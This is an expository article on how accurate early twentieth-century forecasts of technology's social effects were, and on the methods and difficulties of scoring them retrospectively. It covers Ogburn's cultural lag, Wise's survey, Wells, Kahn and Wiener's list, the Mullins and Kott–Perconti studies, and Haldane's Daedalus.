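# How well early twentieth-century experts forecast the social consequences of technology

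## Who made the forecasts, and how an old forecast is scored

Between about 1900 and 1940, people in Britain and the United States published many forecasts of how new technology would affect society. They wrote about aircraft, radio, industrial chemistry and eugenics (the programme of improving human heredity by influencing who has children), and they predicted changes in how people would live, work, govern and fight. Most of the dates they had in mind have now passed, so their forecasts can be checked. Here, a forecast or prediction means a statement about the future that is definite enough to compare later with what happened. A fair amount of what they published is too vague to meet this definition.

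Old forecasts are worth scoring because long-range forecasting is otherwise slow to test. A thirty-year forecast made today, about artificial intelligence or anything else, can't be scored until the 2050s, but those made by interwar forecasters (1918 to 1939) and their predecessors can be scored now. Scoring them might show whether anything a reader could have seen at the time, such as the forecaster's confidence, method or employer, was associated with accuracy.

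### Four groups of forecasters

The best-remembered forecasters are scientists who wrote for the general public. Marschall (2018), in *How yesterday imagined tomorrow*, a review of the historian Peter Bowler's book on the subject, lists H. G. Wells, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and the biologist Julian Huxley among them. They often wanted to warn people. In a broadcast of November 1932, which the New Zealand newspaper the Dominion reported under the title *Grim Warning*, Wells said that men would soon be able to send a parcel of explosives or poison gas through the air to any spot they chose, and he asked for whole university departments of foresight to prepare for such things. But Marschall, citing Bowler, notes that scientists and engineers often promised the public a technological utopia, while literary authors more often described frightening futures.

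Military and civil planners needed forecasts to request money and decide how to spend it. Britain's Royal Air Force, the world's first independent air force, spent the years after 1918 defending its existence. According to the chapter on it in Mansoor and Murray (2019), *Air Forces*, the service under its chief, Hugh Trenchard, showed that it could operate cheaply and put together a credible story about its future strategic power. The story depended on a belief that bombing would quickly break civilian morale. The chapter calls this belief intuitive and speculative, and says few officers were willing to challenge it. Civil departments then used the Air Staff's estimates to plan emergency services. These departments had no air force to defend, but their officials presumably had more to fear from preparing for too few casualties than for too many.

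Sociologist William F. Ogburn of the University of Chicago and his colleague S. Colum Gilfillan were among the first academics to study technological invention systematically (Godin, 2010, *Innovation Without the Word*). Ogburn directed the research for President Hoover's committee on social trends, which reported in 1933, and for a 1937 federal report on technology and national policy. He thought governments should foresee the social effects of machines and plan for them, and he cared much less about predicting the machines themselves.

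Industrialists and popular writers usually had something to sell, such as a device or a magazine. Marschall mentions the inventor A. M. Low, the publisher Hugo Gernsback and the pages of *Popular Mechanics* and *Meccano Magazine*. Guglielmo Marconi, who argued around 1912 that radio would make war inconceivable, was in the radio business. Turney (2017), in a review of *A History of the Future*, reports Bowler's argument that historians have overrated the pessimism of the interwar years because they read literary intellectuals and skipped the optimistic material in less prestigious publications. The groups overlap. Wells sold a lot of books, and Haldane wrote one in 1938 on air-raid precautions, which was a subject for planners.

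### Whether it will exist, whether it will spread, what it will do

One forecast can contain three separate claims. Suppose a magazine writer in 1910 predicted that by 1940 most homes would have a cheap electric machine that washes dishes, and that married women would go out to work as a result. Patent records and shop catalogues can show whether the machine existed by then. Sales figures can show whether most homes had one, which they might not have even if it worked, because it cost too much or broke the plates. The claim about married women is harder to check. Even if more of them had jobs in 1940, the dishwasher may not have been the reason, since a war or a fall in family size could have produced the same change.

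In a definition that Godin quotes, Gilfillan describes the effect of an invention as what people did with it minus what they would have done without it, using substitutes. So anyone scoring a forecast of a social consequence has to estimate what would have happened without the invention, and no records of that exist.

Forecasts failed at each of these steps. In his novel *The War in the Air* (1908), Wells described a world that Louis Brennan's gyroscopic monorail had already transformed. Bowler (2019) points out in *H. G. Wells and the Uncertainties of Progress* that Brennan tested his monorail, but it never came into use. The motor car did spread, and by 1932 Wells was complaining that nobody had prepared for what it did to the roads. Bowler adds that rival inventions can pull society in opposite directions. Wells predicted giant roofed cities based on the skyscraper, then soon afterwards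 predicted suburbs based on the electric train and the automobile.

A consequence also depends on the earlier steps. Ogburn remarked that one car in a city street has no particular social effect, whereas tens of thousands of them at a crossroads cause accidents and then campaigns to prevent them. If the magazine writer of 1910 is 80% sure that the dishwasher will exist, gives it an even chance of spreading if it exists, and an even chance of sending women out to work if it spreads, then the writer's confidence in the whole chain should be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. As this reasoning would suggest, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that American predictions of technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself.

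### Cultural lag

Ogburn nevertheless believed that people could foresee consequences. His theory of cultural lag, which he first set out in *Social Change* in 1922, was the main interwar argument for this view. He divided culture into a material part (houses, factories, machines) and an adaptive part (the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to material conditions). He argued that in modern times the material part usually changes first and the adaptive part follows after a delay, during which the two fit badly.

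American forestry was one of Ogburn's examples. Cutting trees freely made sense while they were plentiful and settlers were few. It stopped making sense some time after the Civil War, because the population had grown and industry was using up the forests, but no extensive conservation movement existed until about 1904. He put the lag at a quarter of a century or more.

Godin reports that Gilfillan measured how long the most important inventions took to mature and found that the whole process lasted fifteen to fifty years, with an average of 33. The effects then arrive roughly in order. Makers and users of the invention change their habits quickly, then industries reorganise, then governments and families adjust, and beliefs change last. Somebody who studies an invention while it is still crude may therefore have decades to work out what it will do and to prepare laws for it.

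Ogburn and Gilfillan's second argument, which they called convergence, was that several inventions often push an institution the same way. If the car, the telephone and the electric railway all make it easier to live far from the centre of a city, a forecast of suburbs can still come true if any one of them fails. Trends also help forecasters. In *William Fielding Ogburn*, a 1959 appreciation for the Society for the History of Technology, the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan explained Ogburn's view that social trends rarely change direction suddenly and that even a major war may have little influence on them.

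He acknowledged that many inventions are abandoned before anyone uses them, that opposing tendencies can cancel each other, and that the remoter effects of one machine get mixed up with the effects of everything else. Robert K. Merton, a younger sociologist, went further in 1949. The encyclopedia article *Social Forecasting* summarises two of his points. The first is that an invention has both a manifest function, the job people want it to do, and latent functions, which are unplanned and possibly dangerous side effects. The second is that people react to forecasts. A rumour that a sound bank will fail can start the run that ruins it. A forecast can also defeat itself, which matters a good deal when scoring Wells and others who gave warnings. If a government heeds a warning and the disaster does not happen, a scorer who checks only whether the predicted event occurred will mark the warning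 as a miss.

Other critics questioned the idea of lag itself. Measuring a lag requires deciding when the law *ought* to have changed. Ogburn had to argue for his starting date in the forestry case, and he conceded that such things are frequently matters of opinion. *Sociology and Scientism*, a history of the discipline, records that fellow sociologists in the 1930s doubted both the concept's usefulness and its neutrality. The thesis *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* argues that the concept lasted because it let social scientists take sides on public questions while appearing only to measure. Cultural lag gives forecasters a reason to expect that institutions will come under strain, and some idea of when. Its more damaging weakness for forecasting is probably that it helps much less in predicting how people will respond to the strain, which is usually what a forecast of social consequences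 is about.

### Hit rate, calibration and baseline

Retrospective scoring means judging old forecasts right or wrong after their dates have passed. The scorer collects the forecasts, decides what each one claimed and by when, looks for records of what happened, and gives a verdict. Most of the scoring then relies on three measures, which a small made-up example can illustrate.

Suppose that in 1920 an engineer makes twenty forecasts about 1940. She says she is 90% sure of ten of them and 60% sure of the other ten. In 1940, six forecasts from each batch have come true.

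Her *hit rate*, the share of her forecasts that came true, is 12 out of 20, or 60%.

Her *calibration* is how closely her stated confidence matches her results. Six in ten of the forecasts she made with 60% confidence came true, which is a perfect match. Of the ten she made with 90% confidence, about nine should have come true, but only six did. If those ten outcomes were independent of each other, a well-calibrated forecaster would do this badly by chance only about once in eighty tries. It is more likely that she was overconfident in the forecasts she felt surest about, which her hit rate alone would not have shown.

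A *baseline* is a simple rule that a forecaster ought to beat, such as "the trend continues". If she gets 12 of 20 questions right (60%) and the rule gets 13, her expertise added no detectable benefit. Her score would look impressive if the rule had got only 5 right.

### Why the scoring is hard

Real forecasts from the period are rarely so orderly. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been, but mostly found reasons why it is hard to tell. His examples date from the 1960s to the 1980s, but the same obstacles apply at least as strongly to older forecasts.

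The first difficulty in scoring an old forecast is vague wording. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to judge, but a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is not, because nobody said how accurate a reliable forecast has to be. Interwar writers were often vaguer. Lord Birkenhead, a lawyer and politician, wrote in *The World in 2030* (1930) that travel, wealth, medicine and even ideas would "change as drastically" in the coming century as in the last. No conceivable record could settle whether ideas had done so. Sometimes the question itself is badly framed. In *ARP*, his book on air-raid precautions, Haldane (1938) noted that, strictly speaking, no gas mask gives complete protection against phosgene, since nobody could live in a room full of the pure gas. But the wearer would be safe at one part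 per thousand, which would probably kill an unprotected person in a single breath. A scorer could therefore mark "masks will protect the public" true or false on the same facts.

Even a precise forecast can be hard to score. Turney recalls that for decades people eagerly expected long-distance air travel but thought flying boats and airships more promising than aeroplanes with wheels. Whether that forecast counts as a success depends on whether the scorer is judging the travel or the type of aircraft. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that forecasts from government documents took more interpretation to score than others, although they succeeded about as often.

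The records needed to check a forecast may also be missing. Even simple numbers can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. When Muehlhauser's scorers checked it, they found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted people from the age of 15. Questions about family life or public morale in 1935 are unlikely to be easier to settle.

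Forecasters also hardly ever put their confidence into numbers. They write "possibly" or "likely", which readers interpret in very different ways. Without numbers, nobody can measure calibration. If half of a person's predictions come true, they were well calibrated if they had given each one a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they had given each one 90%. A scorer who tries to infer confidence from an author's tone may be picking up only differences in writing style.

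Baselines are also mostly missing. A forecaster can get a high hit rate by predicting only easy things, so a scorer needs to know how well an educated layman or a simple extrapolation of the trend would have done on the same questions. Hardly anyone collected such answers at the time. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied experts' political forecasts, gave every question a fixed set of possible answers so that he could compare the experts with random guessing, which is right half the time with two answers and a third of the time with three. For an essay published in 1924, a scorer would have to invent the alternatives afterwards.

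Incentives for accuracy were weak or unclear. Muehlhauser found no sign that the people who produced or funded even the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check them. Few exercises had forecasters compete on the same questions, and some that planned to score forecasts used rules that did not reward honesty. One rule that does reward honesty sets the penalty as the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Under this rule, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a penalty of 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100%. Magazine columnists faced no such penalty, and an air staff could win a budget if its forecasts were believed before the outcome was known.

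Finally, it is hard to tell why some forecasters did better than others. If trained chemists turn out to have a better record than journalists, their training may have helped, or they may have picked easier questions or shorter horizons (the time between a forecast and the date it refers to). An experiment would assign questions and methods to forecasters at random, but nobody did that for these historical forecasts.

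People also remember forecasts selectively. Most arguments Muehlhauser had seen about long-range forecasting were anecdotal, with those who think it feasible listing predictions that look brilliant in hindsight and those who think it hopeless listing the worst mistakes. Careful history does not remove this bias by itself. Turney praises Bowler's examples as well chosen but notes that Bowler took no formal sample, so nobody can compute a hit rate from them. It helps to score every item on a list that someone else drew up in advance. Richard Albright did this with the 100 technology predictions in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurologist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. He assembled eight experts from industry and universities to judge them, as Open Philanthropy (2017) describes. Kahn and Wiener had published the list more than thirty years earlier, so neither their admirers nor their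 critics could choose which predictions counted.

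## Collections of predictions scored in bulk

George Wise made the main attempt to score early twentieth-century predictions in bulk. He trained as a physicist, became a historian and spent most of his career at General Electric, according to his publisher's profile (Plunkett Lake Press, *George Wise*). Wise collected predictions about technology and its effects that Americans published between 1890 and 1940, and compared them with what had happened by 1976. The sample contained 1,556 predictions, according to *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (Armstrong, 1980).

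### What became of 1,556 predictions

Wise found that less than half of the predictions had come true or were on the way to coming true. Because this figure includes predictions still in progress, the share that had already come true may have been much lower. Including them also makes the result depend on when the predictions were scored. Concorde carried passengers from January 1976 until 2003, so a prediction of routine supersonic travel would have looked well under way when Wise published but looks wrong now. A prediction of video telephones would have looked wrong then, but it has since come true.

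According to Wise's abstract, accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to specific expertise. If so, an electrical engineer was no better than a chemist at predicting the future of electricity, and at most slightly better than a journalist.

Armstrong, a specialist in forecasting methods, read Wise's results a little differently, concluding that people with experience in the relevant field seemed to do slightly better than outsiders. He had no wish to flatter experts, since his article advised readers to hire the cheapest one they could find, so Wise's data may well contain a small expert advantage that is hard to distinguish from chance. The abstract gives no percentages for these comparisons, but the sample size allows a rough estimate of how large a gap Wise could have missed. If experts had written half of the 1,556 predictions, and hit rates were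 around 45%, a gap of about five percentage points would have been statistically significant. The real split was probably less even, and many writers must have predicted the same few inventions, which makes the comparison less precise. Even so, Wise could hardly have missed a gap as wide as 60% against 40%.

Other studies that Armstrong reviewed point the same way. In 1950 Kaplan, Skogstad and Girshick had 26 experts in the natural and social sciences forecast 123 events in their fields, and found a small but significant link between expertise and accuracy. In a study from Wise's own period, Alfred Cowles went through 255 editorials by Hamilton, an editor of the *Wall Street Journal*, and found 90 predictions of changes in the stock market between 1902 and 1929. Hamilton got 45 right and 45 wrong. Although these predictions concerned share prices rather than technology, it is striking that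 he could keep a reputation as a successful forecaster for a quarter of a century while doing no better than chance.

Wise also compared predictions of change with predictions that things would stay the same, and neither kind was significantly more accurate. This is a little surprising, because most proposed inventions come to nothing, which should favor predictions of no change. The likely reason is that people rarely publish such a prediction unless somebody else has just predicted a change, so predictions of no change would cluster on the questions most in doubt.

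Some of the gap in accuracy Wise found between predictions of technology and predictions of its effects may come from how the predictions were scored, since a strict scorer might mark a prediction about family life wrong for lack of evidence. Later researchers have mostly scored predictions about inventions and quantities, so their collections can't show how much of Wise's gap is real.

### How H. G. Wells scored 80%

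Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, found much higher accuracy when he scored the dozens of predictions in Wells's *Anticipations* (1901). He judged about 80% of them at least partly right and 60% "extremely accurate", according to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*.

Some of Wells's lead over Wise's Americans is probably real. He expected most people to travel in independent road vehicles while only heavy freight went by rail. He also expected marriage to decline, childless couples to become more common, and machines to become the main means of waging war. These claims were specific, several were about social consequences, and he made them when there were hardly any cars.

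Crabtree's category of "at least partly right" is broad. Wells expected the New York metropolitan area to reach 40 million people, and it had about 19 million when Crabtree was writing. A scorer could pass this forecast because the city grew enormously or fail it because the number was about twice the actual figure. Wells also thought English would become the dominant world language, "but perhaps French", which gave him two chances to be right. *The Wilson Quarterly* also credits him with predicting guerrilla warfare, which Boer fighters were already waging against the British army in South Africa when *Anticipations* came out.

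Selection may also have inflated Wells's score. People still read him partly because so much of what he wrote seems to have come true, whereas Wise's sample included many writers whom nobody now remembers. If a thousand equally skilled writers each made thirty predictions, each with a 45% chance of success, they would get 13 or 14 right on average. The luckiest would probably get at least 22 right, or 73%, and that writer's book would be the most likely to still be in print a century later. Wells was surely not just the luckiest of a thousand equals, but nobody can tell from his score alone how much of it was luck.

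The percentage also leaves out whatever Wells failed to predict. He apparently never considered that women might go out to work in nearly the same numbers as men, and he relegated the aeroplane to a footnote. Missing the change in women's employment was a serious failure for someone writing about the social future, but it does not lower his score in Crabtree's count, because he made no prediction about it that could be marked wrong.

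Selection can also make forecasters look less accurate than they were. *Flawed Forecasts*, a Christian Science Monitor review of Steven Schnaars's book *Megamistakes*, reports his finding that only about 20% of technological forecasts proved accurate. The review describes the book as a reassessment of forecasts that "promised bright futures and went nowhere", so failures may be overrepresented in that figure.

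### One list with several markers

Kahn and Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Different people have marked this list, so it gives a better idea of how much the marking matters. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges rate each item on a five-point scale. According to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016), the ratings were 1 for "Bingo" (a truly remarkable prediction that had materialised), 2 for "Okay", 3 for "Not Yet", 4 for "Oops" and 5 for "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" A prediction counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard.

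This rule is fairly strict. If seven judges say "Okay" and one says "Not Yet", the average is 2.125 and the prediction fails, though it would pass if one of the seven said "Bingo" instead. The scale also mixes up whether a prediction came true with how clever it was, so a correct but dull prediction that gets no "Bingo" fails if even one judge says "Not Yet".

The futurist Andy Hines, who teaches foresight at the University of Houston, was disappointed by Albright's figure and scored the list himself. He found that 49% of the innovations had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% were close. His 49% was within a few points of the Albright panel's figure, although he scored independently and used his own rules. If he had counted the near misses, as Crabtree did with Wells, the score would have been 74%, and Kahn and Wiener would have looked almost as good as Wells. Most of the gap between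 "under half" and "about 80%" can therefore come from how a scorer treats near misses. Hines had earlier put his own and his colleagues' record at about 67%. He says he is usually a soft grader but was deliberately tough on Kahn and Wiener.

Unusually, Kahn and Wiener also gave some idea of how confident they were. They wrote that for each of the hundred innovations one could find a responsible opinion arguing a "great likelihood" of success before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. They may have meant that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen, or only that they agreed most of them were likely.

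Muehlhauser thinks the stronger reading is correct because of a second list in the same book, of 25 "less likely" possibilities that Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%. If the 25 were less likely than the hundred, each of the hundred should have had a probability above 83%. About 45% of the hundred came true, which makes Kahn and Wiener very overconfident. On the weaker reading, in which "great likelihood" means a probability between 65% and 90%, they were still overconfident, but less so. Muehlhauser adds that Kahn and Wiener elsewhere denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. That denial is hard to reconcile with a table of innovations they called very likely.

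Accuracy varied by subject. When Albright sorted the predictions into nine technological fields, about 80% of those on computers and communication were right, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. The four best-rated items included cheap high-capacity communication around the world, pervasive business use of computers, and satellites broadcasting directly to homes. Two of the four lowest-rated items concerned human hibernation, and another was excavating and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computing and communication equipment had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable for some time, so forecasters only had to expect the trend to continue; there was no comparable trend in hibernation.

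### Does accuracy fall with the horizon?

Fye and colleagues tested nine features of technology forecasts and found that only the method and the horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Longer-range forecasts were less reliable. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives the success rates as about 38 or 39% for forecasts of up to ten years and 14% for forecasts of eleven years or more.

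Five years later, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) reported no such decline. Open Philanthropy had commissioned the study and chosen the documents, which included *The Year 2000*, the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth*, several United Nations reports and two NASA forecasts. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts from sixteen of them, all with horizons of ten years or more, and could establish the outcomes of 435. After the team removed twelve extreme cases, the success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at eleven to twenty years and 37% beyond twenty, differences that chance could easily explain.

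A difference in scoring does not obviously explain the gap. Mullins was one of Fye's co-authors, and both studies counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the horizon (the time from the forecast to the predicted date) on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

This is partly because the two studies looked at different horizons. Fye's team compared forecasts of a few years with longer ones, and Kott and Perconti report that the team removed forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers. All the forecasts in Mullins's sample looked at least ten years ahead, and about 60% looked more than twenty. If accuracy drops in the first decade and then levels off, Fye's team would see the drop, while Mullins would see only the level part.

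That still doesn't explain why the success rate was 14% in one study and about 35% in the other. Mullins covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology, and population figures change slowly. But the technology forecasts in Mullins's sample succeeded 37% of the time, so the wider range of subjects can't fully explain the difference. The choice of documents may matter more. Open Philanthropy selected them partly for analytical rigour, and the two NASA documents supplied 34 successes out of 65. NASA was forecasting space technology that it would fund and build, so it had some power to make its forecasts come true. Mullins's team also left out more than 40% of the usable forecasts, because they ran out of time or couldn't find good enough records, and nobody knows how those would have scored.

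The 30% rule also makes distant forecasts easier to get right, because the allowed window is six years wide at ten years and eighteen years wide at thirty. Mullins calculated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time across the whole sample, assuming that events were spread evenly over 59 years. On the same assumption, a guess would succeed roughly 10% of the time at ten years and 30% at thirty. A success rate of 34% at ten years is about three times better than guessing, while 37% for forecasts of more than twenty years is a much smaller improvement. Skill therefore probably declined with distance, even though Mullins's success rate stayed flat. The 14% that Fye's team found is also worse than it looks, because their long-range forecasts had wider windows too.

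### Trends, models and expert opinion

Mullins also sorted the forecasts by how people had made them.

| Method | Successes | Success rate | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 of 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 of 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Gaming and scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% | 1 |
| Source analysis | 1 of 8 | 13% | 1 |
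| Several methods combined | 7 of 7 | 100% | 1 |

Mullins concluded that every method beat a random guess, but the statistical test used can't show this. Mullins tested whether each method did significantly *worse* than guessing, and treated any that did not as better. Expert opinion scored below the 21% for guesses, but not significantly below, so nobody can tell whether it was better or worse. The figures for trend analysis, models and scenarios do support the conclusion, because those methods scored well above 21% on reasonably large numbers of forecasts.

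The gap between trends and experts looks large, and Mullins found it statistically significant. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one report, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer wrote at the RAND Corporation in 1964. Some of its forecasts were so odd that Mullins's checkers suspected they were misreading them. One was that the military would be using a lightweight rocket-type personnel weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942. Expert opinion might have scored quite differently if other experts had written the report, or if it had been clearer. The results for quantitative trends also varied widely from one document to the next. NASA's *Outlook for Space* got 19 of 28 right, the United Nations' forecast of urban and rural population got 17 of 40, and a report by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization got 2 of 10. With so few documents, it is hard to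 tell whether a forecast did well because of its method, its team or its subject.

Fye's team found that quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts overall, but that the events experts predicted were the most likely to happen at some point. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. This would be useful in judging interwar scientists, who often described an invention convincingly but gave no date for it. However, that conclusion did not hold up in Mullins's sample, where only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts in the final analysis came true at any date, against 52 of 78 for quantitative trends. When the experts' events did happen, they happened on average about six years earlier than predicted.

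By subject, forecasts about the economy did worst, at 18%, and those about population did best, at 41%. Mullins then tried and failed to build a statistical model that used a forecast's method, subject, horizon and place of origin to predict whether it could be trusted. The model had to explain at least 80% of the variation in errors, a demanding standard, so a model that helped a little could have existed and still failed.

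The economists and demographers in these documents predicted quantities such as output and population. Few of them asked how a particular machine would change people's lives, so their results are better evidence about the value of following a trend than about forecasting social consequences.

### Military technology for 2020

The most encouraging long-range study is by Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory. They collected 81 statements, published between 1991 and 2000, about what military technology would exist by 2020. The sources were a magazine article, a think-tank report, a scholar's book, the papers of an army study group and a novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists scored the statements, with at least four scoring each one, and the average score was 0.76 out of 1.

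Different definitions of success can explain why Kott and Perconti found 76% and Fye's team found 14%. Kott and Perconti gave a prediction full marks if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had tested and qualified a working system, or if someone was selling or using one, even experimentally. They took no marks off if the technology arrived early. Suppose that in 1996 a writer predicts a robotic scout vehicle for 2020, and an army fields one in 2005. Kott and Perconti would give the prediction full marks, but it would fail under the 30% rule, which requires the vehicle to arrive between about 2013 and 2027.

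Kott and Perconti did not count how many units had a technology, because armies often don't adopt a finished technology until a war requires it, so the count would measure politics as well as engineering. They also excluded the forecasters' predictions about how armies would fight, though they found many of them exceptionally prescient. Their study is a fair test of whether people can predict that a device will exist, but it does not test whether they can predict its consequences.

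Part marks raised the score, as did Kott and Perconti's earlier decision to exclude statements that were too vague. On looser definitions of success the same 81 statements did even better, with 81% at least half right and 89% pointing to a line of research that was still active and promising. A statement could meet the last definition even if nobody had built the weapon it predicted. Kott and Perconti also turned phrases like "it is possible, if sufficient progress is made" into flat assertions, which worked against the forecasters because a cautious author could lose marks for something he never claimed.

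All the judges worked for the US Army, and the study's conclusion, that long-range forecasts can help in managing research money, suited a research laboratory. The marks may still be right, but the study would be more persuasive with outside judges and a baseline, such as how many of the 81 statements an ordinary army officer of the 1990s would have thought obvious. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count the important technologies that the forecasters failed to foresee, an omission that also makes Wells's record look better than it was.

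Their comparison within the list is more trustworthy, because the same judges scored every statement by the same rules. Forecasts about information technology, such as sensors, communications and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, while those about physical things, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. Albright had found much the same split in a list from 1967, and Fye's team found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest. Across these three sets of forecasts, accuracy seems to depend heavily on the subject. There were no computers to forecast in Wise's period, so his low overall figure partly reflects harder subjects.

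Kott and Perconti also mention one study of a social subject. In 1981 researchers listed eighteen possible developments in mental health care, nine predicted to occur and nine predicted not to. Thirty years later, thirteen of the eighteen predictions (72%) had turned out right. Tossing a coin would do that well about one time in twenty, so the predictions probably reflected some skill. Eighteen predictions is a small sample, but the study has a clear baseline, which most of the larger ones lack.

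### The quarrel over futurists

Dan Luu, a software engineer and blogger, took a harsher view of futurists' accuracy. To avoid hand-picking forecasters, he started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored the predictions that were old enough to check. The physicist and broadcaster Michio Kaku got 3% right and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. The predictions of others, including Alvin Toffler, were mostly too vague to score, though Luu thought Toffler tended to predict that a trend would continue just before it stopped.

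Luu's most striking result concerns the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had put Kurzweil's accuracy at 86%, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. Luu checked the list of predictions Diamandis had cited and got 7%. When predictions are loosely worded, the score can depend mainly on who does the scoring. Diamandis, an admirer of Kurzweil, and Luu, a critic, differed by 79 percentage points, while Albright's panel and Hines, who had no particular stake in Kahn and Wiener, had differed by about four.

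Luu blames the poor records on the forecasters' habit of applying big ideas to everything. Kurzweil's big idea was that technological growth accelerates. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. Luu points out that the actual rise was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that it was slowing.

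This does not contradict Mullins's finding that trend analysis did best, because Kurzweil did not simply continue a trend. He rounded up the starting figure and then assumed that the increase would speed up. Extending the American figure would have given a prediction of about two more years of life by 2011, which would not have been far off.

Luu thought that people with deep knowledge of a subject and a habit of learning from their mistakes did much better. He admits that his evidence for this is weaker, because he picked the good forecasters from memory. They included the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored 50%, and the economist Bryan Caplan, who scored 100%. Caplan got his perfect score largely by betting against other people's rash predictions, which takes judgement but not much vision. Wise's results also count against Luu's explanation, since the Americans who predicted within their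 own specialities did no better than anyone else. The habit of learning from mistakes may matter more than the knowledge, but Luu's examples aren't enough to tell.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, reached a milder conclusion from a different sample. On his blog Cold Takes, he considered the nonfiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because he vaguely remembered them as the "Big Three" of science fiction. They were famous for entertaining stories, so he hoped their predictions would show how well thoughtful people do who are neither professional forecasters nor selected for being right.

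Both men therefore tried to choose forecasters without looking at their accuracy. But people may get onto Wikipedia's list by making bold and exciting claims, which are the least likely to come true. Science-fiction writers have a similar incentive, though perhaps less of their reputation depends on it.

The marking was contentious here as well. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". The scorers marked this wrong, even though Sputnik went up eight years later and Yuri Gagarin twelve. Heinlein had just described a couple discussing a visit to an elderly aunt on the Moon, so they took him to mean space travel for ordinary people. They first marked as correct his prediction that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent, apparently because autopilots exist, but then conceded that this was too generous.

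Luu and Karnofsky disagree about what the poor record implies for present-day forecasts. According to the forum post *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, Luu argues that it counts against current efforts to predict the distant future for the sake of later generations. Karnofsky thinks the comparison is in many ways unfair to recent forecasts about AI, because the older writers' predictions were less serious and took less work. That description probably fits a magazine piece by Heinlein, but it fits *The Year 2000* much less well. The book drew on five years of research by the Hudson Institute, Kahn's think tank, and still got fewer than half of its "very likely" innovations right.

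## Scientists' essays about the future, checked claim by claim

When checking a single essay, a scorer can mark the device, the date and the social consequence separately to see which part of a prediction went wrong. A hit rate for hundreds of predictions doesn't show this. To-Day and To-Morrow is a good series to check this way because it consists of short British books whose authors, many of them scientists, tried to describe the future.

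The literary scholar Max Saunders (2018), in *Post-War Imagination and the Narrative of (Future) History*, says the series came about by accident. C. K. Ogden, president of a Cambridge debating society called the Heretics, invited Haldane to give a paper in February 1923. Ogden also advised the publisher Kegan Paul, which brought the paper out that year as *Daedalus*. It did well, and Ogden started asking his friends for companion volumes. By 1931 there were 110 by Saunders's count, or 86 according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *To-day and To-morrow*. Each author described the present state of a subject and then its future, usually 50 to 100 years ahead. The subjects included war, wireless, clothes, marriage and swearing.

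The results were mixed. In Ego Media's *The To-Day and To-Morrow Book Series, 1923–1931*, Saunders quotes A. M. Low's 1924 forecast that "in a few years time" people would chat to friends in the street on a pocket wireless set. Low was right about the device, but nobody made a call on a handheld mobile phone until 1973. In 1928, just after the first talking picture came out, the film critic Ernest Betts wrote that films would still be silent in a hundred years.

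### Haldane's *Daedalus*

Haldane (1924) began *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* by teasing Wells for timidity. Wells had said that, in his opinion, flying machines would be practical in war by 1950, and Haldane promised to make no prophecy rasher than that.

His forecast about energy looks the best today. He thought that in four hundred years rows of metal windmills might cover England and feed high-voltage mains. In windy weather, power stations would use the surplus to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, then liquefy the gases and store them in vacuum-jacketed tanks, probably underground. In calm weather, they would recombine the gases in engines or "oxidation cells", now called fuel cells, to generate electricity. He chose hydrogen because it gives about three times as much heat per pound as petrol, which is roughly right. He wanted enormous tanks because a large tank loses a smaller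 share of its contents to evaporation, which is also right, but he exaggerated the difference. He said a reservoir 100 yards square and 60 feet deep would lose less than a thousandth of the proportion that a two-foot tank loses. If the walls are equally well insulated, the figure is nearer one sixty-fourth, based on surface area relative to volume.

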